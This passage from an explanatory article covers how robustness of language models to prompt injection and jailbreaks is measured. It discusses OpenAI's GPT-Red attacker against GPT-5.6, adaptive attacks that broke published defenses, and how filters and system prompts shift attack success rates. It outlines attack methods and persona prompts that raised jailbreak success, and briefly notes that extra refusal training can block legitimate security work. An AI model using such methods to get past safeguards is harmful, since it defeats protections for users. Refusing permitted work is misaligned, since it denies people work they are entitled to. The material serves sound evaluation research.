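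The rise from 5.2% to 95.9% was for a type of attack that OpenAI already knew about and GPT-Red often used. The lower rates on the held-out sets are better evidence of how models handle unfamiliar attacks, although those sets are deliberately hard and grading errors can keep any model below 100%. The perfect score in the replay is the weakest evidence about new attacks, because the attackers could not adapt to GPT-5.6.

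GPT-Red could adapt in the held-out exercise by querying GPT-5.6 and revising its attacks. It succeeded in less than 4% of attempts. This rate is not comparable with OpenAI's result of 84% for GPT-Red against GPT-5.1, which is a share of scenarios rather than attempts. At 4% per attempt, 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once in 56% of scenarios. GPT-Red had also trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, so an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might do better.

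OpenAI reports in its July 2026 announcement of GPT-Red that it tested for unnecessary refusals and found normal abilities unaffected. The announcement includes no figures, so the side effects are hard to compare with those of WildTeaming's data.

The improvement also seems to be largely confined to prompt injection. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the flagship version, Sol, as about as resistant to them as GPT-5.5. A general improvement in the model's judgment would probably have raised jailbreak resistance too. But the tests differ, and OpenAI describes its jailbreak results as directional rather than definitive.

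### Attacks adapted to the defense

Attack success rates reported for earlier defenses were also low at first but rose under later attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. They chose and adjusted an attack for each defense, using gradients, reinforcement learning or an evolutionary search guided by a language model. They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. Attack success was above 90% for most of the defenses, and the researchers checked the attacks by hand to exclude judge errors.

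Two of the defenses try to keep a model focused on the user's request, one by marking trusted text and the other by repeating the request after any untrusted text. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while the adapted search succeeded more than 95%. Another defense optimizes a protective prompt against known attacks, but an attacker trained by reinforcement learning broke it on 98% of HarmBench goals.

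Three of the 12 defenses, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, train the model on adversarial examples. Nasr and colleagues conclude that none of the 12, including these three, is robust to strong adaptive attacks. The evidence that GPT-5.6 is robust is better than that originally offered for most of these defenses, because GPT-Red could adapt to the model. But the human attacks in the GPT-5.6 test were replays, and human attackers succeeded in every scenario of Nasr and colleagues' contest.

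Nasr and colleagues tested whether attackers with a lot of computing power could break each defense, not how little they would need. A defense that fails their test may still stop casual attackers or make an attack require more computing power.

### Changes in deployed models

Attack success can also change when a company updates a deployed model. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. With the same jailbreak, GPT-4 answered 78% of a set of sensitive questions in March and 31% in June. GPT-3.5's rate fell only from 100% to 96%.

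The GPT-5.6 system card gives a longer series for prompt injection. The table shows the share of attacks that each version resisted, first for known attacks through connected services such as email, then for stronger versions that arrive through web searches and function calls:

| Version | Connected services | Search and function calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
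| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 91.0% |

The test of connected services was nearly at its ceiling by GPT-5.4, so only the other test could still measure later progress. OpenAI trained its models on attacks from early versions of GPT-Red during this period, but its accounts differ on whether this began with GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3, so it is unclear whether the training contributed to the large rise between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

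Wallace and colleagues also took attacks from GPT-Red's training and replayed them on GPT versions it had not trained against. These attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models, and those models might be even more vulnerable to attacks from a new search.

OpenAI reports that it tested GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6, by replaying jailbreaks from previous testing periods and then running new searches with its latest automated attackers. It concluded that Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a set of jailbreak tests on cybersecurity, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Training a model to refuse more disallowed requests could also make it refuse legitimate security work, which needs a separate test.

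Comparisons across system cards are less reliable than comparisons within one. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test data change, and that it tests recent versions of older models, so their scores can differ from those it published at launch. The same model name can also refer to different sets of weights. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI issued a new safety document for updates to GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, which kept their names.

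### Why fine-tuning may not be the cause

When an old jailbreak stops working on a chatbot, fine-tuning is only one possible reason. The company may also have changed its filters or the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. With a filter on the model's output, an outside tester measures

observed success = P(model gives a harmful answer) × P(filter misses it)

If the observed attack success rate falls from 20% to 5%, the model may have become a quarter as likely to give a harmful answer, or it may be unchanged behind a new filter that blocks three-quarters of its harmful answers. Testers can have trouble telling these apart with GPT-5.6, because OpenAI released it with new classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. OpenAI ran its own jailbreak tests without the full set of production safeguards, but people who test the public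 service can't switch those safeguards off.

System prompts can affect attack success just as much. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the model and the attack fixed and changed only the system prompt. They used PAIR and two other methods to generate attacks on seven open models under the default settings, then replayed the attacks after giving the model one of five personalities, such as conscientious or extraverted. They set the temperature to zero.

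One attack method's success rate on Llama 2 7B rose from 2% to 58% when the system prompt described a conscientious personality. Another method's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to 2% under one of the five system prompts. None of the prompts mentioned safety. Plain harmful requests failed under all of them, so a test without jailbreaks would not have shown the differences.

Everyday instructions had similar effects. In one case with a default success rate of 14%, asking the model to act as a philosophy tutor raised the rate by 50 percentage points, while asking it to act as a performance engineer lowered it by 10. Rewording a prompt also changed the rate. One description of an agreeable personality gave a success rate of 6%, but ten paraphrases of it averaged 18.4%.

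Park and colleagues' results for two successive Llama models show how much this can distort a comparison between versions. These are the success rates of one attack method on 50 requests:

| System prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 88% | 90% | +2 points |
| Conscientious | 76% | 86% | +10 points |
| Extraverted | 80% | 38% | −42 points |

The newer model looks about as vulnerable as the older one, somewhat more vulnerable, or much less vulnerable, depending on the system prompt. A fair comparison therefore requires the same system prompt for both models, but testing only one prompt isn't enough to describe the effect of an update.

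Park and colleagues tested small, older models, so the size of these shifts may not carry over to current commercial ones. They also found that activations just before the answer predicted whether a jailbreak would succeed. This fits the earlier work on refusal directions, but they did not test whether changing those activations would change the outcome.

Attack success can also depend on an account's history, because OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more readily for users flagged as potentially high risk. Someone who repeatedly tests jailbreaks might be flagged, so a fall in their success rate could result from their account history rather than a model update.

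A developer can separate some of these causes by running the old and new weights with both the old and new system prompts, first without filters and then with them. If the new weights are safer under both prompts with the filters off, the filters can't be the reason. But changes in general training may also have made the new weights safer, so to credit the attack data, the developer would need to compare them with an otherwise identical model trained without it.

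In a related experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained copies of a smaller GPT-5 model against three attackers. Two had fixed weights, one of which could try its attacks on the defender first, and the third learned during training. Using the attacker that learned raised resistance to held-out direct prompt injections fastest and to the highest final level. This is better evidence about the effect of attack data than the comparison of GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.6, because the main difference between the copies was the attacker.
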